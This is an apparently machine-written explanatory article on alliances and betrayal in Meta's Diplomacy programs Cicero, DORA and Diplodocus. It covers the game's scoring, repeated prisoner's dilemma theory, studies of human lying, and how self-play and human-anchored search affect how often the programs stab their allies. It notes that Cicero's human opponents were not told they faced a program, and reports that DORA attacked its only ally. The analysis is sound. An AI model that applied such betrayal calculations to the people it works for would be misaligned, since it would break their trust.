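# Alliances, trust and betrayal in Cicero's Diplomacy play

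## The rules of Diplomacy and the cost of breaking an alliance

Cicero is a computer program that Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players bargain in private and nothing enforces their promises. It negotiated in ordinary language with people who had not been told that one player was a program, and over 40 online games it scored more than twice their average, according to Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. It mostly kept its promises. Perhaps it had calculated how losing a partner would hurt it later, or perhaps it had picked up the habits of human players who already take that harm into account. We can't tell which from its moves alone, because either loyalty or betrayal can help a player in Diplomacy.

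### The board, the orders and the need for help

Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954 and first published it in 1959. Each player controls one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Of the 75 regions on the map, 34 are supply centres, and the number a player holds determines how many armies and fleets they may keep. Russia starts with four centres and the others with three, which leaves 12 unowned. Players usually take these within the first few turns, and after that they can gain centres only from each other. A player who holds 18 centres, a majority, wins outright.

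A game year has a spring turn and a fall turn. Before each turn the players talk, usually two at a time and in private, and they may say anything. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), neither spoken nor written deals are binding. Every player then secretly writes one order for each unit, and all the orders take effect at the same moment, without dice. Players therefore can't be sure whether a partner will keep a promise until the orders are revealed. In no-press Diplomacy, a version without messages, players can signal only through their moves.

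A unit can hold its ground, move to a neighbouring region, or support another unit's hold or move. A fleet can also carry an army across water. Only one unit may occupy a region. Every unit has a strength of one, and a tie leaves all units where they were, so an attacker cannot dislodge a defender without support. Each support adds one to the strength, and the supporting unit may belong to a different player. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, give an example in which an English army in Belgium attacks a German army in the Ruhr with support from a French army in Burgundy. The attack succeeds by two to one, and the German army has to leave. If a second German army had supported the defence from Munich, the strengths would have been tied at two each.

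A player without allies struggles to attack and defend at the same time. France, for example, opens with three units. Two of them together can make one attack of strength two, which a defender with a single supporter can stop, and that leaves one unit to guard against England, Germany and Italy. If France makes an agreement with a neighbour, the neighbour's units can join the attack, and the French units that would have guarded that border can go somewhere more useful. But leaving the border unguarded also makes betrayal possible, because the neighbour can easily cross it. Players call attacking an ally or breaking an agreement with one a "stab".

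### What a stab gains and what it can cost

In Cicero's games a player who reached 18 centres took the whole score and everybody else got nothing. Far more often nobody reached 18, and play stopped by agreement or at the end of 1908, after 16 turns of movement. The score then followed a rule called sum of squares:

score = (own centres)² ÷ (sum of the squares of all players' centres)

Squaring the number of centres favours players with more of them, so one with eight scores four times as much as one with four. A player's score also depends on how the other players have divided the remaining centres.

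In an invented position late in a game, one power has been eliminated, two allies hold nine centres each, and the four other survivors hold four each. One ally is considering a stab that would take two centres from the other.

| Position | The player who stabs | The ally | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alliance holds | 9 centres, 35.8% | 9 centres, 35.8% | 4 centres, 7.1% |
| The stab succeeds | 11 centres, 51.7% | 7 centres, 20.9% | 4 centres, 6.8% |
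| Retaliation follows | 7 centres, 24.7% | 7 centres, 24.7% | 5 centres, 12.6% |

In the first row, the squares add up to 226, and 81 is 35.8% of that. The stab raises the player's score by almost 16 points. But if the ally then turns its remaining units against the player, and the neighbours take centres while the two large powers fight, the player ends up about 11 points lower than if it had stayed loyal.

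A player who stabs an ally gains before the ally can respond, because the ally has already written orders for that turn. Centres change hands after the fall turn, and players then add or remove units to match, so a well-timed stab also leaves the victim with two fewer units to respond with. This is the best argument for stabbing, and it gets stronger towards the end of the game, since a player stabbed in fall 1908 has no next turn in which to respond.

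In this example, the victim could retaliate purely to improve its score. It has seven centres in both the second and third rows, but its score rises from 20.9% to 24.7% because reducing the leader's centre count shrinks the total by which every player's score is divided. The four bystanders gain even more, so a player planning a stab should expect both the victim and the bystanders to have some interest in undoing it. If the second and third rows were the only possible outcomes of the stab, and the ally were sure to stay loyal otherwise, the stab would beat loyalty on average only when the chance of retaliation was below about 59%.

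Loyalty is also risky, because the ally can make the same calculation, and whichever player is betrayed first drops to 20.9%. Under this scoring, even an ally who keeps every promise can lower the loyal player's score. If the ally takes one centre each from two of the smaller powers, the loyal player still has nine centres, but its score falls from 35.8% to 32.1%.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

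Game theorists study this trade-off in a much simpler game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns R, and if both defect, each earns P. If only one defects, the defector earns T, the temptation, and the cooperator earns S. Because T > R > P > S, defecting in a single round pays more whatever the other player does.

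Now let the game go on, with a chance δ after each round that another one follows. Suppose that both players cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for ever, the harshest punishment available. Keeping faith earns R in every round, which comes to R/(1−δ) in expectation. Defecting earns T once and P in every round after that, which comes to T + δP/(1−δ). Keeping faith is at least as good when

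δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so cooperation can hold if there is at least an even chance of another round. A larger payoff for betrayal raises the threshold, and a worse payoff after the alliance breaks lowers it.

The formula leaves out S, the payoff for cooperating alone, because it assumes that each player is certain the other will start out cooperating. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andres, 2023) drops that assumption. Its players think that, with probability p, the partner will cooperate until betrayed, and will otherwise defect from the start. With S = 0 and the numbers above, a player who thinks the two kinds of partner equally likely needs δ to be at least 0.6 before cooperating makes sense. If talking to the partner raises p to 0.8, the threshold falls to about 0.53, still above the 0.5 needed when the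 player is certain.

Andres tested this in the laboratory with a 75% chance of continuation, varying both S and whether the subjects could talk. Talk and a higher S both raised cooperation. S had this effect even among subjects who had talked, as one would expect if conversation reduces doubt about a partner without removing it. A Diplomacy player is in roughly the same position after a friendly chat, which binds nobody but still changes what each side expects.

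In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared experimental games that ended at random with games of fixed length and found that the prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunism. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) surveyed such experiments in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* and found more cooperation where the payoffs and the chance of continuing could sustain it. The formula gives a condition under which cooperation is possible, but people who meet it may still fail to cooperate.

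Diplomacy differs from this model in some ways that favor cooperation and others that favor betrayal. First, it is a single game that ends. When both players know which round is the last, the standard argument works backwards from it. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there. Their behavior in the round before therefore can't affect the last round, so they defect in that round too, and so on back to the start. Real people have resisted this logic since it was first tested. The mathematician Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments around 1950 in which neither coached nor uncoached subjects behaved as the argument predicts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* records.

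The argument also fits Diplomacy less well than it seems to. It requires a last round in which defecting is always the better move, but two allies who share no border, or whose units are all committed against a common enemy, may have nothing to take from each other in fall 1908. Still, a player generally loses less by breaking a promise as the end of the game approaches. In Cicero's league, players could not see each other's usernames during play, so a bad reputation could not follow anyone into another game and could only discourage betrayal within those 16 turns.

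The payoffs T, R, P and S are also fixed in the textbook prisoner's dilemma, while in Diplomacy they change every turn and depend on geography. A stab may win a single centre and make a lasting enemy, or it may bring a player to 18 centres and end the game before the victim can retaliate. It can also leave the victim too weak to retaliate, which cannot happen in the prisoner's dilemma because the injured player is always as strong as before.

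The other five players can also respond to a stab, even one that did them no harm. They can punish the stabber, refuse the stabber's next offer, or join whichever side is winning. They must judge the stab from public orders, without seeing the private promises behind them. If France marches into Munich, everyone sees the move, but of the other players, only Germany knows whether France had promised to stay out, and Germany has a motive to exaggerate. Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* (2023) warn new players that those who lie consistently will end up without willing allies. This is a publisher's advice, not a measurement, but the penalty it describes has no counterpart in a two-player game.

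### What human players do

Niculae and colleagues studied how human alliances in Diplomacy end. They collected 249 games from two online platforms, with about 145,000 messages between players, and judged friendship and hostility by the players' orders rather than their messages. Supporting another player's unit counted as friendly, while invading that player's territory or supporting one of that player's enemies counted as hostile.

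Friendships were about five times as likely to turn hostile as hostile pairs were to make up. The chance that a friendship would end was 35% after two seasons (a season is one turn) and 23% after the pair had helped each other for ten or more. The chance that a hostile pair would reconcile was 7% after two seasons of conflict and 5% after more than ten.

The threshold above assumed that punishment never ends, and judging by the feud figures, human players come fairly close to that. They may not be acting out of resentment, since two neighbours already at war often have good military reasons to carry on. Either way, the stabber is unlikely to get the partner back. The fall from 35% to 23% is harder to interpret. Long cooperation may build trust, or badly matched pairs may break up early and leave the well matched ones, whose units never got in each other's way. Counts like these cannot distinguish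 between the two explanations.

To look for warning signs, the researchers narrowed their definition. They counted a betrayal only if it ended a friendship with consecutive, reciprocated acts of support over at least three seasons and was followed by at least two hostile acts. They matched each case with a friendship of similar length, at a similar point in its game, that never ended in betrayal, and they looked only at messages sent before the last friendly act. The eventual betrayers were more cheerful than their counterparts in lasting friendships. They were also a little more polite than their victims, and they talked less about future plans. In the longer friendships, betrayers became less polite and more cheerful as the break approached, and players who made more and more plans and requests were at higher risk of betrayal.

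These signals are faint. A statistical classifier that used them distinguished seasons of friendships that ended in betrayal from seasons of lasting ones 57% of the time, against 52% by chance. Niculae and colleagues note that the victims did no better than chance, but that follows from how they chose the cases, because a player who foresaw the betrayal would have stopped helping and the friendship would not have entered the data in that form. The classifier's low accuracy shows that the conversation before a betrayal looks very much like the conversation before another year of alliance. A player, human or not, who wants to know whether an ally will stay loyal has to look mostly at the board and at what the ally stands to gain.

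Orders show who attacked whom, but not who was lying. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) studied lies directly by collecting 17,289 messages from 84 players in 12 games, each of which lasted more than a month. Senders marked whether each message was meant to be truthful, and receivers marked whether they believed it. The senders' labels help because a broken promise is not always a lie, since the sender may have meant it and later changed plans. A model that used the conversation so far and the balance of power between the two players could detect lies nearly as well as the receivers. However, the sample is small, and players who have to label their own lies as they tell them may lie somewhat differently than they otherwise would.

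Players who gain ground in human Diplomacy tend to send more cooperative messages, which would be surprising if deception were the main route to success. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages in human games from webDiplomacy, the site that also supplied Cicero's training data, and compared the labels with each player's yearly gain in centres. Discussing concrete moves had the strongest correlation with gains (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20), while reassurance had a weaker one (0.15). These correlations are modest, and the cause may run the other way, since a player who is doing well has more people to talk to and more to arrange. Reassuring messages also need not be honest.

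### Policy, value and self-play

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. An action in Diplomacy is a set of orders, one for each of a player's units. A policy might give 70% to a set that keeps an agreement, 10% to a set that breaks it, and the rest to other sets.

A value function is a learned estimate of the final score that a player can expect from a position, so the program does not have to play every line through to 1908. In the invented example, the position after the stab scores 51.7% if the game stops there. A good value function would instead give roughly the average of the endings that tend to follow when one player has 11 centres and a wounded neighbour has seven. If injured players struck back in the games the program learned from, that average already includes some of what the attacker later loses to retaliation,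 and the program can act on it without any notion of trust. However, a value function that uses only the current board gives the same estimate whether the 11 centres were won by treachery or honestly, although the other players may treat the two winners very differently.

A best response is the action or policy that scores highest against a given prediction of what the other players will do. It depends on that prediction and on how many future turns the score includes. If an ally is predicted to leave a border open this turn, the best response is to attack when only this turn counts, but it may be to keep the agreement when the score also includes the years of war that would follow.

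A set of policies is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own policy. The prisoner's dilemma above has at least two equilibria when δ is large enough. Two players who cooperate until betrayed are in equilibrium, and so are two players who always defect, since neither would gain by cooperating alone.

In self-play, an agent improves by playing copies of itself. In finite two-player games where the players' interests are strictly opposed, such as chess, some self-play methods converge to a policy that no opponent can beat on average, provided the game is balanced. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that this guarantee disappears in games that involve cooperation, even with unlimited computing power. Copies of one program can settle into steady alliances or constant betrayal, and either pattern may be stable as long as only copies are playing. The people the program later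 plays with may follow different customs.

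## DORA: learning by self-play without human games

A year before Cicero, *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy by playing copies of itself, without seeing any human games. Any patience in its play must have come from what followed its moves in those games, not from human habits. DORA beat some of the best human players at a two-player version of the game, but its results against people were mediocre in the seven-player game without messages.

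### Why self-play is enough for two opponents

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Let v be the first player's average score in an equilibrium of such a game. The first player's equilibrium policy averages at least v against any opponent. If some opposing policy could push that score lower, the second player would gain by switching to it, which an equilibrium rules out. By the same argument, the second player's equilibrium policy holds any opponent to an average of at most v.

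*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) points out that the equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable, so a program can work one out in advance without knowing whom it will face. Suppose two laboratories train programs separately and arrive at different equilibria. When the first player from one laboratory meets the second player from the other, its own policy guarantees it at least v, the game's value to the first player, and its opponent's policy limits it to at most v, so it gets exactly v.

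Seven-player Diplomacy is zero-sum too, since the scores add up to 100%, but two allies can both gain at a third player's expense, or both lose. By definition, an ally cannot profit by departing from an equilibrium, but doing so may lower both its own score and the program's.

### A game with two equilibria

In a hypothetical game, two allies must each decide, without talking, whether to attack a common enemy in the north or the south. An attack needs both of them. If they choose the same place, each can expect a final score of 30%. Otherwise, each can expect 10%.

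Going north is better whenever the partner goes north more than half of the time. Suppose an untrained program goes north 55% of the time. Against a copy of itself, it scores an average of 0.55 × 30% + 0.45 × 10% = 21% by going north and 19% by going south. Training therefore makes the program go north more often, which raises the average score for going north, until every copy always goes north and scores 30%. If the program had started at 45%, every copy would have ended up going south. Both outcomes are equilibria, since a player who switches alone drops to 10%.

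If the program then plays with people, who go south 90% of the time, going north scores 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%, while going south would score 28%. Its value function still puts the position at 30%, the value among copies of itself. This error also affects earlier decisions, because the program would turn down a safe position worth 20% with any partner for an alliance that actually brings 12%. More self-play would not correct the estimate, since no copy ever goes south.

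Customs about revenge can mislead a program in the same way. In the late-game stab described earlier, loyalty was worth 35.8%. If copies of a program retaliated 30% of the time, the stab would be worth 43.6% on average, and the program would be right to learn it, but against people who retaliated 80% of the time, the same stab would be worth only 30.1%. A program could thus take full account of later consequences and still betray its human allies too often, because it had learned what to expect by playing against copies of itself.

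### How DORA learns

DORA has two neural networks, a value function and a policy that proposes actions worth considering. Both start out random. DORA needs the proposals because a unit has 26 valid orders on average and a player may have up to 17 units, so a turn often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions.

At each turn of a self-play game, DORA samples 250 actions for each player from the proposal network and keeps the most probable, up to 50 per player. It then treats the turn as a one-turn game, using the value function's estimates for the positions the orders could produce as payoffs.

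To find an approximate equilibrium of the small game, DORA uses a procedure called regret matching, which runs for 256 rounds. In each round every player draws an action, and DORA works out how each alternative would have done against the actions that the others drew. It adds the difference to a running total for that alternative, its regret:

regret(a) ← regret(a) + (payoff of a) − (average payoff of the current policy)

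In the next round, each player chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probability proportional to that regret. In the north-south game, both allies start out equally likely to go north or south, which is worth 20% on average. If both draw north, the regret for north rises by 10 points and the regret for south falls by 10, so both allies go north from then on. With two opposed players, the average policy over all the rounds approaches an equilibrium. This isn't guaranteed with seven players, though similar methods had worked well in six-player poker.

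DORA usually plays the policy that it has just computed. About one time in ten it picks a candidate at random instead, so that it also learns what follows from moves it does not favour. It then corrects its estimate for the position:

V(s) ← (1 − α)·V(s) + α·[r + γ·Σ σ(a)·V(s′)]

Here s is the current position, a is a combination of actions by all the players, σ(a) is the probability of that combination in the computed equilibrium, and s′ is the position it leads to. The reward r comes from the result of the game, with no bonus for gaining centres along the way. α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets how much weight later rewards get. DORA moves its estimate for a position towards the average of its estimates for the positions one turn later. Meanwhile, the proposal network learns to predict σ so that it suggests better candidates next time.

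These corrections carry the result of a game back turn by turn, from the last turn towards the opening. The researchers also began with a phase in which the value function learned directly from how games ended. DORA therefore searches only one turn ahead but judges the resulting positions by an estimate of the final score, which can include the later harm from a stab if its copies usually retaliate.

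The last part of the method searches for good actions that the proposal network has missed. In one game, a human Austria faced a French army that DORA had placed in Tyrolia, next to several Austrian centres. Austria had more than four million valid actions, but only two would dislodge the army. Humans found the answer quickly, while DORA had not included it among its candidates and overrated its own position. To find such moves, DORA takes a player's most likely actions, picks a spot on the map and gives random new orders to the units around it. It tests 1,000 of these variations against the computed equilibrium. If the best one improves the player's expected score by enough, DORA adds it to the candidates and solves the small game again, up to six times. This is a version of the double oracle technique, and DORA stands for Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration. The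 final program proposed the Austrian move without any extra search.

### Two players, then seven

The two-player version, France against Austria, keeps the full map and the usual rules but leaves nobody to ally with. Five strong players from webDiplomacy, including the top-ranked player of this version, played 26 games against DORA after practicing as much as they wanted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side, for 87% overall. Correcting for luck in DORA's own random choices lowered the average to 78%, with a standard error of 4 points.

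DORA was still far from an exact equilibrium. A second program that the researchers trained only to beat it won 90.5% of its games against DORA. The guarantee for two-player games holds for an exact equilibrium, but DORA became superhuman without reaching one.

For the seven-player game, the researchers used a smaller network and left out the search for new actions in an early stage of training to reduce computation. They then tested DORA in games with two programs trained on human games. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DipNet, which imitates the orders in a collection of more than 150,000 human games. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced SearchBot, which also starts from imitation but adds a search one turn ahead. This search resembles DORA's but uses a value function learned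 from human games.

In each test, one program played against six copies of another. An equal share would be 14.3%.

| The single player | The six others | Score of the single player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |

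Playing against six DipNets, DORA scored more than an equal share, but not by much for a program with search. SearchBot scored 49.4% in the same test. Even DipNet's method, which has no search, reached 23.4% when the researchers retrained it with a network like DORA's.

DORA does not seem to be simply a weaker player than SearchBot, since a single SearchBot scored almost nothing against six DORAs. Six copies of any program have an advantage over an outsider, because they share the same customs and the outsider has nobody to work with. But six SearchBots had the same advantage over a single DORA, and that DORA still scored ten times as much as the single SearchBot did.

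Two DORA training runs used the same method without human data but different random seeds, and each did badly in games against copies of the other. Neither a lack of human knowledge nor a difference in search can explain this. The researchers concluded that separate runs may reach different equilibria. They compared only two runs, so it is unknown how many such equilibria there are or how much they usually differ.

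### Starting from human play

A natural remedy would be to start self-play from a program that already plays like a person. Bakhtin and colleagues tried this by first training both networks on human games, then continuing with nearly the same self-play as DORA's, but without the search for new actions. After 100,000 training updates, this variant scored 20.5% among six SearchBots, almost twice DORA's result. After 300,000 updates, that score had fallen to 18.6%, and its score among six DipNets had fallen from 30.6% to 25.3%.

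Each of these scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so the declines could be chance. The declines were larger in another variant, where the actions that players considered during training games always came from the original imitation of humans. Between 50,000 and 300,000 updates, that variant's score fell from 36.3% to 28.4% among six SearchBots and from 45.6% to 35.9% among six DipNets. More training made the program worse at playing with human-like partners, and the researchers got their best results by stopping early.

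Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) observed this drift away from human play more directly in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They checked how often a program's most probable order matched the human player's order in games held back from training. The two matched less often as training went on, both for DORA and for the variant that had started from human play. Self-play has no rule that keeps a program close to human play, even if it starts there.

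Paquette and colleagues tried self-play two years before DORA. They started from DipNet and trained it against itself with a simpler method that used no search. One self-play agent among six DipNets won 14.0% of its games outright, while one DipNet among six self-play agents won 6.2%. Their overall ratings did not differ significantly.

Later researchers have disagreed about how to read this. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) describe the self-play agent as worse among human-imitating agents. But when Gray and colleagues scored it by sum of squares, it earned 18.9% against six DipNets, more than an equal share. Anthony and colleagues used a different scoring rule and got 15.1%. Self-play made the agent a much harder opponent in a group of six than alone, without making it worse at beating DipNet. DORA's results show the same pattern.

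The self-play agent did cooperate differently from DipNet. Paquette and colleagues ran 1,000 games in which copies of one program played all seven powers, and counted how often units supported another power's units. They called such support effective if the attack or defence would have failed without it. The self-play agent gave 9.1% of its support orders to other powers, compared with 7.4% for DipNet, but only 5.3% of that support was effective, compared with 10.2% for DipNet.

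The earlier agent's loss of cooperation could have come from its reward rather than from self-play. Half of that reward depended on gaining and losing centres from one phase to the next, which favours a quick capture over a lasting partnership. DORA was not rewarded this way, so the earlier agent's figures do not carry over to it.

### DORA among people

The 2022 researchers entered a retrained DORA in a tournament played without messages, where it played 50 games, each against six people. Its average score was 13%, with a standard error of 3 points, compared with 14.3% for an equal share among the seven players. It ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five games by Elo, a rating that also accounts for the strength of the opponents and the starting country.

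The score alone is consistent with average human play, since the shortfall is well within the error. But an average result is disappointing for a method that produced superhuman play in the two-player version.

Weak search is one possible explanation for DORA's low score. DORA looks only one turn ahead, but so does SearchBot, which scored 26.6% in 116 anonymous games against people on webDiplomacy. The two programs met different opponents, so this comparison is rough. Diplodocus, a later agent that plans while staying close to human play, also searched only one turn ahead and scored about twice as much as DORA in the same tournament. Search depth is therefore unlikely to be the main problem.

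DORA may still have missed good moves within that one turn. Bakhtin and colleagues took a program trained from scratch without the search for new actions, then added that search for a short final stage of training. The program's score against six SearchBots rose from 3.5% to 8.0%. More training of this kind might have helped DORA. Some of its trouble with people probably came from ordinary weakness at a game with an enormous number of moves.

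DORA may also have misread the signals people sent through their orders. When players can't send messages, a support order both gives practical help and signals friendship. DORA's networks receive the current board, the previous one and the latest orders, so their input includes these signals. But they could learn what a signal meant only from how copies of DORA behaved after giving it. No experiment changed the signals while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

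More broadly, DORA and people may have had incompatible conventions, of which a misread signal is one example. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of two players who want to attack a third. They have to agree on which unit moves, which one supports it and where, because a support order does nothing unless it matches the move exactly. Each arrangement can be stable once everybody follows it. This explanation has the best evidence because it also accounts for why the two DORA runs failed to work with each other. However, it is impossible to tell from the scores which conventions differed. The differences could be in the details of a joint attack, or in how to treat an ally who has left a border open.

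DORA's tournament results do not show that it was short-sighted. It learned from whole games, and its value function estimated final scores. The same training produced a program that played very well over whole games against a single opponent, and SearchBot scored almost nothing against six copies of the seven-player version. A short horizon could make a program do badly with people, but a program with a long horizon could also do badly if it chose its moves as if its neighbours would behave like copies of itself.

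DORA's networks receive only the current board and recent orders, not a record of earlier years. Copies of DORA could still punish each other over many turns, since two players can keep fighting simply because they fought last turn. But after a quiet turn, a copy could not tell a neighbour who had once stabbed it from one who had not, as a human could, unless the units or centres still showed the difference. SearchBot has the same short memory, but it learned to value positions from games between people who remembered past betrayals, so its estimates can include the average effect of their grudges.

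### How DORA treated its allies

There is little direct evidence about alliances, trust or betrayal in DORA's play. DORA never exchanged messages, so it made no promises that anyone could check. The results are mainly scores, and they don't include how often DORA attacked a player who had been helping it or how the victim responded.

The closest thing to such evidence comes from three Diplomacy experts who reviewed the tournament agents for Bakhtin and colleagues. Each expert read seven of DORA's games, one for each country, without knowing which agent had played them. All three thought it was weak. One singled out a game in which DORA, as France, attacked its only ally, Italy. The same expert wrote that in a game as Turkey, DORA repeatedly seemed to expect that Russia would not attack. This expert found its signalling orders fairly good but thought it misjudged what people were likely to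 do and made no allowance for players who would rather take revenge than make their best move.

The second expert complained that DORA started fights in places where it had no reason to be and failed to support potential allies. The third observed that it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it.

These remarks fit the earlier example in which people retaliate more often than copies do. If a copy of DORA fought back only when that was its best move, DORA had little chance to learn how much an angry neighbour could hurt it. But the experts read only 21 of its games between them, and they inferred its expectations from its orders. They also saw blunders, some of them unrelated to other players, so some attacks on allies may have been blunders too.

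## Diplodocus: planning that stays close to human play

DORA learned only by playing copies of itself, and it followed the conventions it had learned there when it played people. Meta's next program for no-press Diplomacy, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but a penalty kept its play close to human play. It finished first in the tournament in which DORA averaged 13%. Cicero's planner used the same method, with an anchor policy that also depended on conversation.

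### How piKL works

A program that has to work with people needs to predict what they will do. The simplest approach is imitation: a network learns from human games how likely a person is to choose each action. In Diplomacy, such a network predicts moves fairly well but plays worse than the people it imitates. Searching for the most valuable action produces much better play, but often leads to moves that few people would make. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) combines imitation and search in a method called piKL.

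Under piKL, each player tries to score well while staying close to a fixed anchor policy, which is the imitation network. The player maximises

utility = expected value − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's policy, τ is the anchor policy, and λ is the anchor strength, which sets how much straying costs. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

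KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · ln[π(a) ÷ τ(a)]

The sum runs over the actions a that the player might take. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as π puts more probability on actions that are rare under the anchor. Suppose people stab an ally 10% of the time in some position. A policy that stabs half the time has a divergence of 0.51 from theirs, and one that always stabs has a divergence of 2.30.

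For a given prediction of the other players, the best policy has a simple form. Let Q(a) be the expected value of action a. Adding a little probability to that action changes the player's utility at a rate of Q(a) − λ·ln[π(a) ÷ τ(a)] − λ. At the best policy the rate must be the same for every action, because otherwise the player could gain by moving probability from one action to another. Solving for π gives

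π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) ÷ λ)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and the probabilities still have to add up to 1.

Suppose the stab is worth 0.05 more than loyalty, on a scale where 1 is the whole score. The human odds of a stab are one to nine, and the formula multiplies them by exp(0.05 ÷ λ). The last column covers the case where the stab is worth 0.05 less, perhaps because the ally would retaliate.

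| λ | Stab rate if a stab gains 0.05 | Stab rate if a stab loses 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 9.6% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 94% | 0.07% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

Taking logarithms separates two possible reasons for loyalty:

ln(odds of a stab) = ln(odds in human play) + (gain from the stab) ÷ λ

The first term on the right is human habit, and the second is calculation, including any later retaliation that the value function takes into account. When λ is 0.1, a stab has to gain 0.22 to become as likely as loyalty. When λ is 0.0001, a gain of 0.00022 is enough. A player with a strong anchor can therefore be loyal simply because people usually are, even if its value function misses the later harm from a stab. A player with a very weak anchor stays loyal only if loyalty has the higher value according to its predictions and value function.

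The gain from a stab also depends on what the other players do, and their policies depend on everyone else's. piKL therefore works in rounds, as DORA's search did, but each player sets its next policy by applying the formula to the average value of each action so far. An extra term reduces the effect of these averages in early rounds, when they are still noisy, and shrinks as the rounds go on.

The anchor can also determine which custom the players adopt. In the earlier game of two allies who must both attack in the north or both in the south, people went south 90% of the time, but copies of a program could learn to always go north. If those copies then apply the piKL formula with λ at 0.1, each goes south 55% of the time, even though a player scores 0.2 less by going south against a partner who always goes north. That makes going south more valuable, and the next two rounds raise the figure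 to 92% and then 98%. With λ at 0.01, the same loss would outweigh the anchor and the copies would stay in the north, so a weak anchor may fail to bring a program back to human customs once it has left them.

Jacob and colleagues tested several values of λ in no-press Diplomacy, with a value function learned from human games. They measured how often each version correctly predicted a unit's order in 226 held-out human games, and how well it scored against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy did, and its score was 1.4 times as high. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without an anchor and predicted human orders about 6% better.

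A mild pull towards human play thus made the program stronger, presumably because its neighbours played like humans. Self-play programs were much worse at predicting orders. DORA got 29.1% right, and the variant that always took its candidate actions from an imitation of human play got 37.8%. *DipLLM* (2025), which adapts a language model to the game, still describes piKL as a typical way to search for an equilibrium.

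### Predicting others and choosing a move

People differ in how closely they calculate, so Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single λ with a range of values, from which the search draws one for each player in every round. Players with a high λ mostly follow habit, while those with a low λ go for the highest expected score. When Diplodocus played, the values were 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, each equally likely.

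In the invented case, where a stab gains 0.05, these four settings give an average stab rate of 77%. If the stab loses 0.05, the average is 1.6%. With a single λ of 0.001, that losing stab would be practically impossible. Using a range keeps it possible, because players who mostly follow habit still make the mistake 6% of the time.

Diplodocus chose its own moves with λ at 0.0001. The other players could not know this, so in the search they respond to a Diplodocus whose λ could be anywhere in the range. Diplodocus's own moves are then very close to the best response to theirs. On the first turn it used a λ of 0.01 instead, so that its openings would be more varied and more like those of people.

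Playing the best response to the imitation policy would be simpler, but that policy sometimes makes terrible moves that a competent person would avoid. A program that relies on opponents making such moves will overrate risky attacks. Under piKL, even a player who mostly follows habit makes bad moves less often than the imitation policy does.

With such a low λ, Diplodocus favored the more human action only when the alternatives had almost equal value, so it did not stay loyal to an ally just because people usually do. Human play influenced its choices mainly through its value function and its predictions of what the other players would do. It also influenced which actions the search considered, since these came from a policy network first trained to imitate people.

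### Learning the value of a position

Diplodocus trained much as DORA did, but with piKL in place of regret matching. The researchers first trained both of its networks by imitation on about 46,000 games from webDiplomacy, using only the moves of the top-rated half of players. They kept the anchor policy fixed throughout training and left out DORA's search for missed actions, which they found unnecessary with a human anchor.

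The resulting value function estimates the final score if everybody keeps playing well and in a fairly human way. DORA's value function assumed that everybody would play like DORA. One that assumes pure imitation of human play has a different flaw, because it overestimates how often players blunder. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of a stalemate line, a defensive formation that an attacker cannot break if the defender plays accurately. A value function that overestimates the chance of a defensive error will undervalue this formation.

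Diplodocus had two versions. In training, players in Diplodocus-High had a λ of 0.01 or 0.1, while those in Diplodocus-Low had 0.0001 or 0.1. Both versions used the same search settings in actual games, so any difference in how they treated allies came from what their networks had learned.

An invented case shows how the two might learn different lessons about retaliation. In the late-game stab described earlier, the stabber scores 51.7% if the victim does not retaliate and 24.7% if the victim does, compared with 35.8% for staying loyal. Suppose people retaliate 80% of the time, even though doing so here lowers their score by half a percentage point. Victims would then retaliate 79% of the time with λ at 0.1, 71% with λ at 0.01, and practically never with λ at 0.0001.

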